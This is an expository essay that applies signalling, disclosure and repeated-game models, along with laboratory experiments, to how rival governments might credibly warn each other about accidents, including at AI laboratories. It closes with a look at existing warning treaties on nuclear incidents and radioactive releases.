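Rivals usually have more than one issue to settle. At Vienna in 1961, President Kennedy told Nikita Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos", because he wanted to convince him that the United States would make no concessions on Berlin. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) opens with this remark and builds a model around it. In the model, nothing a threatening state says makes its opponent more likely to back down when only one issue is in dispute, but its threats can be believed when there are two.

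In his worked example, each issue has a 60% chance of being important enough for the sender to fight over. The sender values peace with both issues settled its way at 50 and war at 20. Losing an unimportant issue subtracts 5, and losing an important one subtracts 35. If the sender names one issue, the other state concedes that one and holds firm on the second. If the sender says that both matter, the other state concedes both with 64% probability and otherwise concedes neither.

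| What matters to the sender | Result if it names one issue | Result if it says both matter |
|---|---|---|
| One issue | 45 | 39.2 |
| Both issues | 20 | 39.2 |
| Neither issue | 45 | 46.4 |

A sender that cares about only one issue does best by naming it, since asking for both risks a war it doesn't want. A sender that cares about neither issue bluffs by claiming that both matter. Despite these bluffs, the other state's estimate of the chance that the sender will fight for both rises from 36% to 69% after this claim, because senders that care about only one issue don't make it.

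Trager's model is about threats of war and applies to warnings only by analogy. After an accident, A might want B to disconnect shared networks and to close its ports to A's ships. If A says the ports can stay open, its request about the networks becomes easier to believe. A government that calls every incident an emergency gives up this advantage.

### Reassurance and threats

An accident report is partly a warning and partly a reassurance. A wants B to act against the danger, but also to accept that the event was no attack and that nothing worse is hidden. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, concludes that reassurance is harder to signal than a threat. In coercive bargaining, states exaggerate how much their goals conflict to win concessions, while in reassurance they play the conflict down so that the other side won't protect itself against them.

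The main difficulty in making an accident warning believable is that reassuring gestures harm honest states. A state that intends to fight loses little by threatening to, but a peaceful state that opens its laboratories gives away secrets and becomes easier to attack. Suppose A gains 8 if B trusts it, and loses 3 from an inspection if it is innocent or 12 if it is hiding a weapon. An innocent A accepts the inspection and a guilty A refuses, so B can tell which it is facing. But if an innocent A keeps unrelated military secrets in the same building, it might lose 9 from the inspection. It would then refuse too, and B could not tell it from a guilty state.

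Shifts in power add to the problem. A rising state that is still weak has good reason to behave well, whatever it plans to do once strong, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it will act later. A threat from a rising state is easier to believe, because the state will only become more willing to fight. B may also be unable to tell which issue is driving A's conduct. A hostile state wants B to think that its unfriendly acts concern something B cares little about, whereas a state making demands gains by being open about its priorities, as in Trager's example.

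Yoder's theoretical argument suggests that B will find "we have had a disaster" easier to believe than "it is contained", though he doesn't claim that reassurance is impossible.

### When a pause separates true warnings from false ones

A could back its warning with a costly signal, an action that convinces B because a sender with different information would not find it worthwhile. Yoder points out that the cost to a dishonest sender is what makes the signal convincing. An honest sender may bear a smaller cost, or none.

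Take the warning about the shared training method, and suppose A halts its own programme when it gives the warning. Slowing B is worth 5 to A. If the danger is real, B's stopping is worth 6, because a disaster in B's laboratories would also hurt A. Each month of pause costs A 2 if the method is safe. If the method is dangerous it costs only 1, since A couldn't have used it at full speed anyway. A pause of t months therefore leaves A with

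5 − 2t if the warning is false, and 6 − t if it is true.

A liar gains nothing by accepting a pause of more than 2.5 months, while an honest A would accept one of up to 6. If B believes only warnings that come with a pause of, say, three months, only true warnings will come with one. An honest A then gets a payoff of 3, while a liar would get −1.

| | A liar gives up beyond | An honest A accepts up to |
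|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5 months | 6 months |
| Slowing B is worth 14 (15 if the danger is real) | 7 months | 15 months |
| Pausing costs 2 a month whether or not the danger is real | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| A liar can keep 60% of its work going in secret | 6.25 months | 6 months |

In the last row, no pause can make the warning credible, because any pause long enough to deter a liar is too long for an honest state to accept. B's ability to see whether A has stopped therefore matters as much as the length of the pause. In the second row a pause still works, but because the race is close, an honest A must give up seven months to show that its warning is true.

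A token pause of a week does little to show that a warning is true. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel to Sobel and Crawford's model, in which misreporting carries a penalty, and finds that as the penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

B also may not have three months to wait while A pauses. It could instead stop at once and start again the day A does. If A counts half of B's losses as gains, a false warning then benefits A only if B loses more than 4 from each month's pause, twice what A loses. B should therefore be most suspicious of a warning from a state that is well behind, because that state gives up less by stopping.

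### Evidence that proves only part of the claim

Most accidents leave evidence that is stronger than a bare claim but weaker than full proof, such as a damaged log or a test that fails some of the time. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who investigates in private, chooses how to investigate, and has limited room to misreport the findings.

His numerical example fits a state, A, that wants its rival, B, to believe in a danger. B initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the method is dangerous. If its estimate reaches 40%, B slows down, which is worth 1 to A. If it reaches 80%, B stops, which is worth 3 to A. A can always say nothing, but it can send a technical report only if its own tests have put the chance of danger at 50% or more. B's experts can confirm that the chance is at least 50%, but not how far above 50% it is.

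If B could watch the tests, A would design them to leave B with a belief of either zero or 80%. B would then stop in about 31 cases out of 100, and A would gain 0.94 on average. But B can't watch them. If B took each report to mean 80%, A could loosen its tests to produce more reports without B noticing, and would keep doing so until a report meant exactly 50%. B foresees this and takes every report to mean 50%, the lowest value consistent with the report. B therefore slows down in half of all cases and never stops, and A gains only 0.5.

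Escudé proves that the receiver will be as sceptical as B whenever the sender always wants the receiver's belief to be higher and can prove something that helps it even on the most sceptical reading. The receiver then also learns everything the sender found out. If the sender can't prove anything that helps it on that reading, there is always an equilibrium, the best one for the sender, in which it investigates nothing and reports nothing. This would apply here if A's report could establish only a 30% chance of danger, because B wouldn't act on 30%.

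Changing the standard of proof in the example gives the following results.

| Chance of danger a report must establish | Reports in 100 cases | False alarms among them | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 31 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 28 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Raising the standard from 50% to 90% helps A as well as B, because B then gives A's reports more weight. The best standard for B is certainty. Escudé shows that if only conclusive evidence is verifiable, the sender chooses to find out the whole truth and then reveals it.

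The same scepticism should apply when a state wants to prove that an accident is contained. B should trust A's safety certificate only as much as it would trust the weakest test that could have produced it, and A can earn more trust by agreeing to a stricter test.

Escudé assumes that investigating is free and can settle the question, but in the first days after an accident it often can't. If the best available tests could raise the probability of danger only to 70%, a rule that required certainty would leave B with no warning, while a 70% standard would at least get B to slow down.

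## Can repeated dealings keep rivals honest about accidents?

A costly pause or a technical report can make a single warning believable. But rival states deal with each other for decades, and a government that hides an accident this year may need its rival's warning next year. In a repeated game, the same players face the same kind of choice repeatedly, so the prospect of receiving future warnings can make honesty worthwhile now.

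### What a hidden accident costs later

Suppose each state has one accident a year and both always report. In the original table, a state gets 10 when its rival warns it, because it protects itself and punishes the rival. It gets −8 when it gives a warning. Reporting is therefore worth 10 − 8 = 2 a year to each side. Assume the only penalty for concealment is that both states stop reporting for good once either catches the other hiding an accident.

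Governments care less about next year than about today. The discount factor measures by how much, and here it is 0.9, so a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now. Losing the arrangement from next year on costs

2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.

Hiding an accident saves A 8 today, but A loses 18 if the accident is exposed, which happens with probability q. A therefore reports if 18q is at least 8, or q is at least about 0.44. If q is 0.5, A's expected loss from hiding is 9, which exceeds the 8 it saves, so it reports. If exposure also brought the detection model's one-time penalties, D + F = 15, A would report once q reached about 0.24.

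Repeated dealings can also keep B from punishing A's warnings. If neither state punishes a warning, each gets 2 when it warns and 6 when it is warned, or 8 a year. By punishing, B would gain 4 once and lose 72 in future cooperation. A would see the sanctions, so B could not expect to avoid that loss. B would still hold back even if each state had an accident only once in 18 years, and if B holds back, A has no reason to hide anything from it. Repeated dealings therefore prevent open punishment much more easily than they prevent concealment.

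But B can exploit an accident in secret, or it may see a chance worth far more than 4, such as an attack before A recovers. In either case, hiding an accident still saves A 8.

### When suspicion is mistaken

B usually has to infer concealment from evidence such as a network outage, an evacuated building or a nervous informant, any of which may have an innocent explanation. This is imperfect monitoring, in which players see only noisy signs of whether others kept their word.

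Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a false alarm ends the arrangement although nobody has hidden anything. Let V be the arrangement's value at the start of a year. An honest state gets 2 that year, and the arrangement survives with probability 0.9, so

V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 2/0.19 = 10.5.

Discounted to today, next year's V is worth 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.5, down from 18. Hiding an accident also adds less than before to the chance that the arrangement ends, raising it only from 10% to 50%. The expected loss from hiding is therefore 0.4 × 9.5 = 3.8, far below the 8 that A saves. With q at 0.5, A would report only if false alarms occurred in about 1% of years or fewer.

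Permanent punishment is wasteful when innocent events often set it off. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Firms cannot see each other's output, so a low price may mean that one of them cheated or only that demand fell. They therefore restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger, compete for a fixed time, and then restrict output again.

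A limited suspension of warnings works in the same way. With the same 10% and 50%, its effect depends on how long it lasts:

| Suspension after an alarm | Value of the arrangement to an honest state | Expected loss from hiding an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 17.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Permanent | 10.5 | 3.8 |

If hiding an accident saves A 8, no suspension is long enough to deter A. If hiding saves only 2, a five-year suspension is enough, and it preserves much more of the arrangement's value than a permanent break would.

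In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every suspension follows a false alarm. B knows this but still has to suspend the exchange, because A could safely hide accidents if B excused alarms that were probably false.

B can also change how much evidence it requires. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes Pearce on later work he did with Abreu and Stacchetti. He explains that punishing more mildly on a wider range of evidence is generally less efficient, because the weaker evidence is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. Suppose B waits for evidence so strong that it catches only 20% of hidden accidents but raises a false alarm in only 1% of years. If B responds to such evidence with a permanent break, hiding lowers A's payoff by 3.1 on average, more than under the five-year suspension, and the arrangement is worth 18.3 to an honest state instead of 14.6.

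### Suspicions that only one side can see

In the model so far, both states know when an alarm has gone off. In practice B's evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message that it will not show to A. Economists call this private monitoring. A cannot tell whether B has grounds for suspicion, and B can claim to have them when it has none.

Park (2011), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studies the problem in trade, where governments can promise low tariffs and then secretly hinder imports in other ways. Each country has only private, uncertain evidence of the other's hidden barriers. In the model, a country that becomes suspicious imposes a tariff that the other can see, so both know that a period of punishment has begun.

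For this to work, a country must gain nothing by inventing a suspicion or ignoring a real one. Park (2009), an earlier working paper with the same title, derives how long the punishment must last. The country that starts it gains at first, because for one period it alone has raised its tariff. Both countries then lose from the tariff war, which must last just long enough for the first country's loss to cancel its gain.

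With the numbers for A and B, suppose B's open step is a round of sanctions that gains it 4, after which both states stop exchanging warnings. The suspension costs B 2 a year. Two years of it cost 3.4 in present value and three years cost 4.9, so B is indifferent if the suspension lasts two years and has about a 40% chance of lasting a third. Park's punishments also end with a random extension. But a suspension long enough to make B report its suspicions honestly may be too short to make A disclose its accidents. A loses 10 from the sanctions and another 4 from the suspension, all starting a year later. With q at 0.5, its expected loss is 6.3, so A still hides an accident if hiding saves it 8.

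Park finds that the losses from a trade war must be twice as large when both countries start punishing at once as when only one does. Otherwise a country could cheat, then accuse its partner and face only a short trade war. Cooperation also requires that the risk of triggering punishment rise faster and faster as hidden trade barriers grow. The risk of punishment for hiding an accident could plausibly rise in a similar way with the accident's size, since large accidents are harder to hide.

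Park also shows that the best agreement tolerates some cheating. To prevent all of it, countries would have to react to such weak evidence that they would often start tariff wars when no one had cheated. The United States, for example, puts countries that protect its intellectual property poorly on a "Priority Watch List", but threatens mainly the worst offenders with sanctions. By the same logic, B should probably overlook signs of a small hidden accident.

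A neutral body can help even if it cannot enforce anything. In Park's model, the World Trade Organization (WTO) judges whether a violation has occurred and tells countries when to punish. Because the WTO gains nothing by lying, the length of a punishment no longer has to be set to keep the accuser honest. If the evidence is accurate enough that punishments are rare, the best punishment is short and falls only on the suspected cheater, and the other country gains from imposing it. If punishments are frequent, probably because the evidence is poor, the best one is a permanent tariff war. In Park's numerical comparison, the WTO helps most when evidence is fairly accurate.

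Rivals would find this hard to copy because Park assumes the WTO has access to everything each country has observed, and rivals guard their intelligence sources.

### Rare accidents and routine reports

The arrangement was worth 2 a year because each state had an accident every year. In general, its yearly value is the chance of an accident multiplied by the net benefit of exchanging warnings. If each state has an accident once in five years, the arrangement is worth 0.4 a year, and each state loses 3.6 if it ends. A would then hide an accident even if it were certain to be caught.

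When serious accidents are rare, repeated dealings can sustain honesty only if warnings are extremely valuable to the receiver. Suppose each state has a serious accident once in 50 years, the sender still loses 8 by giving a warning, and q is 0.5. The receiver would have to gain about 97 from each warning, 12 times the sender's loss. A warning of an epidemic might be worth that much, but a warning of a laboratory fire would not.

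Because accidents are rare, a state's record also gives little evidence of whether it is honest. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A reports every accident or hides every one. Accidents happen in 10% of years, and each hidden one has a 50% chance of exposure. A state that hides everything then has a 60% chance of going ten years without being caught. If B knows only that A was not caught in that time, its confidence that A is honest rises from 50% to just 63%.

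Routine reports of small events help with both problems. Suppose each state has ten minor incidents a year, such as a program that breaks a rule inside a laboratory. Each report raises the receiver's payoff by 0.4 and lowers the sender's by 0.2. The exchange is then worth 10 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 2 a year to each state even if no serious accident ever happens, and a state caught hiding a serious one would again lose 18. If B had only a 20% chance of discovering each hidden incident, A would have an 11% chance of hiding all ten for a year without being caught. A year in which B discovered no hidden incidents would therefore raise its confidence in A from 50% to 90%. B would also notice if A's reports suddenly stopped.

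But a hostile government can also report small incidents, since each report lowers its payoff by only 0.2. Its record would look the same as an honest state's until it had something big to hide.

### Building trust in order to spend it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, which gives even an enemy a reason to behave like a friend for a while. Sobel also describes when it is advantageous to exploit a reputation.

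The same calculation applies to a state that loses 2 a year if it loses its rival's trust. With q at 0.5 and no false alarms, a state that cares only about its own payoff reports an accident if hiding it would save less than 9, and hides it if the saving would be more. Years of honest routine reports are therefore good evidence about how A will handle middling accidents but poor evidence about how it will handle a disaster. B can limit the risk by relying on A for little at first, and for more only as the exchange grows more valuable to A.

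Trust is also hard to sustain when both sides know when the arrangement will end. If it will run for only five more years, A loses 7.4 if it collapses, so A would hide a major accident now even if exposure were certain. B can foresee this and has less reason to be honest in the years before. That makes the arrangement worth less in still earlier years, and so on back to the start. But if B thinks A may be honest by nature, this can be prevented, because even a calculating A then has a reason to act honestly until near the end.

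Reputation matters even more when A can prove nothing. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) treats diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that repeats forever. Similar states face different situations over time, and a state caught bluffing is less able to communicate in the near future and less likely to get what it wants. On her *Research & Publications* page, Sartori warns that the article's mathematics contains typos and refers readers to the appendix of her book.

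The false warning about a shared training method gained A 5 by slowing B down. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that A will need B to believe something A cannot prove, and that being believed is worth 6 to A. A's credibility is then worth 1.8 a year. If B has a 50% chance of discovering a false warning, lying is unprofitable only if B would disbelieve A for at least ten years after discovering it. A state that seldom needs its rival's trust would lose less by being caught, so its rival has less reason to believe its warnings.

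*A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player who announces an intended action before each round and can become known for honesty rather than for any particular action. A government could similarly publish its rules for reporting accidents, so that its rival could check its conduct against them. However, each opponent in the model considers only the short run, whereas a rival government plans ahead.

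### New governments and unequal risks

Setting the discount factor at 0.9 assumes that whoever decides whether to hide an accident will still care about the arrangement in later years. Suppose A's leaders have a 20% chance of losing office each year and don't care what happens after they leave. Their effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and losing the arrangement lowers their payoff by 2 × 0.72/0.28 = 5.1. If hiding an accident gained them 8, they would hide it even if exposure were certain. Officials in a permanent agency might value the exchange for longer, which would make disclosure more likely if they, rather than the leaders, decided what to report.

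A change of government also makes it unclear whose reputation is at stake. New leaders may open the files and blame their predecessors for an unreported accident. If B accepts this and continues the exchange, the leaders who hid the accident go unpunished. If B ends the exchange, it punishes a government that has just been candid and gives later ones a reason to keep the files closed.

The arrangement also has to be worthwhile for both states. Suppose A has an accident every year but B has one only every second year. A loses 8 a year by warning and gains an average of 5 from B's warnings, so it does better by leaving. A avoids a loss only if B has at least four accidents for every five of A's. B gains 6 a year and could pay A to stay, but Park notes that countries rarely pay each other compensation for violating trade agreements, and a rival may be even less willing. If B instead halved the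 sanctions it imposes after a warning, A would gain 2 a year and B would still gain 4. Park also says that a difference in size between two countries may limit their ability to enforce an agreement on their own.

### Making up after a breach

A permanent break hurts B as well as A, so once B has caught A hiding an accident, both would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again. A knows this in advance. If they make up after one year, A loses only 1.8 by being caught. With q at 0.5 and no false alarms, the suspension would have to last 21 years to deter A from hiding an accident when doing so saves it 8, and throughout that time both governments would have to refuse a reconciliation that would benefit them both. Park cites Ludema's argument that the WTO's dispute settlement procedure can weaken cooperation in this way, because countries talk before they punish and so must rely on weaker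 punishments.

B has less reason to forgive A if B benefits from the punishment, as the accuser does in Park's short, one-sided version. Suppose a state caught hiding an accident must admit its rival's inspectors for two years and loses 10 a year by doing so, while the exchange of warnings continues. The expected loss from hiding an accident is then 0.5 × (9 + 8.1) = 8.6, which is enough to deter A. If caught, A would narrowly prefer to accept the inspectors, because that is worth 1 to it in total and leaving the arrangement is worth nothing. A could also hide little while the inspectors were there.

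But B would have a reason to accuse A falsely, since an accusation would get B's inspectors into A's laboratories. This penalty would therefore need a judge both states trust, or evidence that B is willing to show.

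## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

The models assume that government B works out what government A's silence implies, and that A foresees B's response. Economists test such assumptions by having volunteers play the games for money. The volunteers act as sellers, thieves or employees rather than states, but they face similar choices about what to reveal and when to cheat.

### Do receivers distrust silence enough?

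*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unraveling with 324 people over 45 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, senders reveal every number above 1, and receivers take silence to mean 1.

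Senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 earned more than revealing it, because receivers who saw nothing tended to guess too high. When Jin and colleagues asked the players what they expected of each other, the senders' expectations were accurate on average. Receivers knew that almost nobody revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers.

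The same mistake could undo the benefit of shared logs. In the earlier example, if A could prove a clean record in 99% of clean months, silence would make B too suspicious for A to hide every accident. But if B wrongly thinks A would show its logs in only 80% of clean months, silence raises B's suspicion to only 36%, and A hides every accident.

Many people who strategically withheld bad news as senders failed to suspect bad news when they were receivers and the sender stayed silent. A government might likewise hide its own bad news, knowing that silence reassures others, and still be reassured by its rival's silence.

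Players did not correct the mistake through practice alone. In one version of the experiment, they kept the same role throughout, and in another they switched roles at random. Neither group reached the predicted behaviour in 45 rounds. Late in the session, Jin and colleagues told the second group how often senders had revealed each number, but its players still did not behave as predicted. In a third version, players switched roles and also learned after every round what the number was, whether the sender had revealed it and what the receiver had guessed. This group did eventually play as the theory predicts. A government may learn what its rival did not disclose only years later, if at all, so it gets much less feedback than the third group did.

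An earlier experiment matched the theory more closely. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) set up markets in which sellers knew the quality of an item and could either reveal it or auction the item "blind". Behaviour gradually came to fit a model in which buyers "assume the worst" about hidden items. Competition between buyers may have helped, since a bidder who thinks too well of a hidden item is likely to win it and overpay. B, by contrast, is harmed by misreading A's silence only when an accident reaches it. Jin and colleagues add that auctions leave room for other biases to affect what sellers disclose.

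### Do heavier penalties reduce cheating?

In Tsebelis's inspection game, a heavier penalty leaves the number of violations unchanged and only leads inspectors to check less often. Rauhut tested this with 196 people in Leipzig (*Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, 2009). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the design in detail. Players earned money in a quiz, and half of them could then steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check for theft and earned 10 for catching one. Players got new partners in each of the 30 rounds. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15, and the order varied between sessions.

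In theory, with these payoffs, theft should occur half the time under either penalty, and the inspection rate should fall from 5/6 to 1/5. The observed changes come from slides Rauhut presented in 2006.

| Change when the penalty rises from 6 to 25 | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | None (stays at 50%) | Down 21 percentage points |
| Inspection | Down 63 points (83% to 20%) | Down 15 points |

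The heavier penalty therefore reduced violations. Inspectors inspected less often, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the model predicts, so thieves had good reason to steal less. For example, at an inspection rate of 50%, stealing gains 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points on average under the light penalty and loses 7.5 under the heavy one.

Rauhut and Junker compared experimental results with computer simulations of players who misjudge what others are doing or choose partly at random. They conclude that people do both, and that this is why punishment deters crime.

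If governments behave like these players, this departure from theory would help a warning system. In the inspection game between A and B, theory predicts that raising F from 5 to 30 would cut B's investigations from 53% of silent months to 20%. If B's investigators cut back by only 15 points, as the Leipzig inspectors did, they would still investigate 38% of silent months. A would then lose an average of 0.38 × 40 = 15.2 by hiding an accident and 8 by reporting it, so it would report every time. The 15-point figure comes from a student experiment, so the calculation shows only how much A's reporting depends on B's investigators staying alert.

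A second experiment, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015), tested the other half of Tsebelis's argument, that the way to reduce violations is to change the inspectors' incentives. Among its 200 participants, better rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted. They also increased inspections, although in equilibrium the inspection rate does not depend on inspectors' rewards. Cheaper or more rewarding investigations should therefore reduce concealment whether governments play the equilibrium or behave like the participants in Leipzig.

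Other experiments found weaker responses to penalties. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015), players could take money from others, and third parties decided on uncertain evidence whether to punish them. Potential takers responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to the size of the sanction. The third parties' decisions depended on the quality of the evidence, and they did not become more reluctant to punish as the sanction grew, as Becker feared juries would. This is mildly encouraging for penalties that depend on other governments joining in, although good evidence is often scarce after a hidden accident.

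Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a scheme that moves people between two groups according to their record. The groups face different inspection rates and fines, so a violation can lead to harsher treatment later. B could treat A similarly by investigating more after catching A hiding something. In the experiment, compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, so a small change in q or F that should move A past its disclosure threshold may not change its behaviour much.

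### Fines and bonuses

*Encouraging compliance* (2012), a working paper from the University of Amsterdam, compared punishing violations with rewarding compliance in an inspection game. In theory, fines in this game should reduce violations, and bonuses for people found complying should increase violations. This differs from Tsebelis's prediction, as expected if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses.

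Suppose B receives 25 in compensation whenever it catches A hiding an accident, in addition to the 100 that the discovery is worth. An investigation still costs 5, so B is willing to investigate if it thinks there is a 4% chance, rather than 5%, that A is hiding an accident, and A hides 38% of its accidents instead of 47%. If B instead has to pay A 2 whenever an investigation finds nothing, that chance has to be almost 7%, and A hides 66% of its accidents.

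In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted. If states behaved the same way, B could compensate A for an inspection that found nothing without encouraging much more concealment.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues also studied a repeated version, in which an employer saw the results of each round and could then reward or sanction the employee. When employers could act only after an inspection, rewards and sanctions reduced shirking and raised joint earnings equally well. When employers could act without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards.

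This supports treating a state more gently when it warns of an accident than when it is caught hiding one. It also suggests that discretion may do less harm than the commitment problem implies, because employers often rewarded people without being forced to. But an employer earns more when an employee works well, whereas B may gain from A's troubles.

### Talk and bargaining

People also tell the truth more than theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. As predicted, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receivers'. But their messages were more informative than in the model's most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more than they would in that equilibrium.

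A reluctance to lie could make warnings useful even where they would be worthless in theory. In the example of the shared training method, B heeds a warning only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 40%, and the method is dangerous in 20 cases out of 100. If scruples limited A's false warnings to fewer than 30 of the 80 safe cases, more than 40% of its warnings would be true and B would act on them. The receivers' trust is a less certain advantage, because a government without scruples could exploit it.

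Some people avoid lying by saying little. Jin and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which senders could tell the truth, lie or withhold information. In one, some senders stayed silent even though silence carried a cost. In the other, senders with middling information sometimes sent vague messages. Similarly, a government official who refuses to lie may still send only a vague notice that "an incident is under investigation".

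The best-known departure from theory in bargaining experiments is that people in ultimatum games often refuse a small share of the money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. In the earlier example, B could cut its offer to a damaged A from 0.4 to 0.2 and still expect A to accept. If B expected a damaged A to refuse anything below 0.3, it would offer 0.3, and A would lose only half as much by admitting the accident. But if B did not foresee the refusal and offered 0.2, the two could go to war over an offer that A should, in theory, have accepted.

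### What students can show about governments

Rauhut drew his participants from a list of 692 Leipzig students. Those who could steal began with an average of €22, and theft cost them about €16 of it. That is a significant sum for a student, but losing it is very different from facing sanctions or losing office.

Such an experiment is good at separating causes. Field studies have reached conflicting results on whether punishment deters crime, and many things change at once in the places they examine. In Leipzig the same people faced both penalties, in varying order, so the researchers could attribute the fall in theft to the penalty. The game was also very simple. When players depart from equilibrium even in a game like that, it is risky to assume that governments will reach equilibrium in a more confusing situation.

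Jin and colleagues warn against assuming that effects in other settings would be the same size as theirs. Governments employ analysts to work out what a rival's silence means, and these analysts usually have more time than laboratory volunteers, so they might be more sceptical than Jin's receivers. But they get less practice, because serious accidents are rare, and a warning that reaches them may not reach leaders in time.

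Unlike the volunteers, who had no history of conflict with their partners, a rival government may be too suspicious rather than too trusting. Excessive suspicion would make silence worse for A and could push it to disclose, much as preemptive sanctions do. It would also lead B to dismiss true warnings that came without proof.

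## How do existing warning agreements between rivals handle these incentives?

Rival governments have signed agreements to warn each other of some dangers. One covers the accidental detonation or launch of a nuclear weapon, another covers radioactive releases, and a third covers disease outbreaks. The first is between two rivals, while the other two are open to all states, but rivals belong to them and face the same incentives.

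### An accident that looks like an attack

In 1971 a technical fault or an officer acting without orders could have looked like the start of a nuclear war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) prints the treaty that resulted from this worry, with a short history. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, American and Soviet negotiators set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

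Under the agreement, each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same if its missile warning systems pick up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. It must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory towards the other. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side "may inform" the other, but doesn't have to.

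In the game of the two governments, A was safe as long as it said nothing, but after an accidental launch, silence is more dangerous than explaining. A missile in flight would also be hard to hide. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B will retaliate if A stays silent and a 1% chance if A explains at once, and that A would lose 1,000 if B retaliated. Explaining therefore reduces A's expected loss by 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. If we count B's restraint as part of the benefit of warning, h is 40 and D is still 10, so A wants to report the accident even if nobody would punish it for hiding it.

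B still has to believe A, and one clause may help by requiring the state whose weapon is involved to make every effort to disarm or destroy it before it does damage. An attacker would not want to destroy its own missile, so destroying it is a costly signal that A is not attacking, at least where it is technically possible and B can see it.

The second duty, about unidentified objects, is unusual because A has to report its own confusion. B then has a chance to explain what A is seeing before A acts on it, but B also learns something about what A's radars can detect.

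Speed matters more in these cases than in any of the earlier examples. An American government paper on the hotline (National Security Archive, 1977) describes a September 1976 protocol that introduced short, prearranged coded messages to cut transmission time. Agreed wording also means leaders don't have to argue about phrasing during a crisis, as the Politburo did after Chernobyl.

The agreement has no inspections or penalties, and the two sides promise only to consult each other. It can do without penalties because it mostly requires warnings that a government would want to send. If a fire in a missile silo killed the crew but could not set off the warhead or be mistaken for an attack, A would have a good reason to hide it, and the agreement would not require A to report it.

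Notices of planned launches have lasted best. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) explains that earlier agreements had covered only some launches of long-range missiles from land and submarines. According to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), the United States and Russia still exchange these notices despite poor prospects for reviving arms control between them, and Russia and China have a similar agreement, as do India and Pakistan. Like other routine reports that take little effort, the notices are weak evidence of what either side would do about an accident it could hide, especially as a rival with good radars would see most of the launches anyway.

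### Fallout that crosses a border

Governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text from the Centre for International Law) in Vienna in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. A state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states that may be affected if an accident has released or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. For any other nuclear accident, states "may notify". The list of facilities covers every nuclear reactor "wherever located" but leaves out nuclear weapons.

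After the first notice, the state must promptly send details:

- the facility, and the assumed or established cause
- the quantity, composition and likely form of the release
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast where it will go
- the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures taken or planned away from the site

Neighbours can check some of the reported details, such as the composition of the release, against their own measurements, but they cannot check the cause this way. The reporting state also only has to send the data it has at the time, so a government that has not investigated much has little to send.

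The disclosure threshold suggests a reason for the split between "must" and "may." Take D = 10 and h = 2 again, and suppose a state that hides an accident it had a duty to report faces an extra penalty of 5. A then reports when the chance of detection, q, is at least 0.53 with the duty and at least 0.80 without it. The duty therefore changes A's decision only when q lies between those two figures. Foreign instruments are very likely to detect a large release, so A reports it either way. An accident that stays inside the building might have a q of 0.1, so A hides it either way, and the extra penalty would have to be at least 70 to make A report it.

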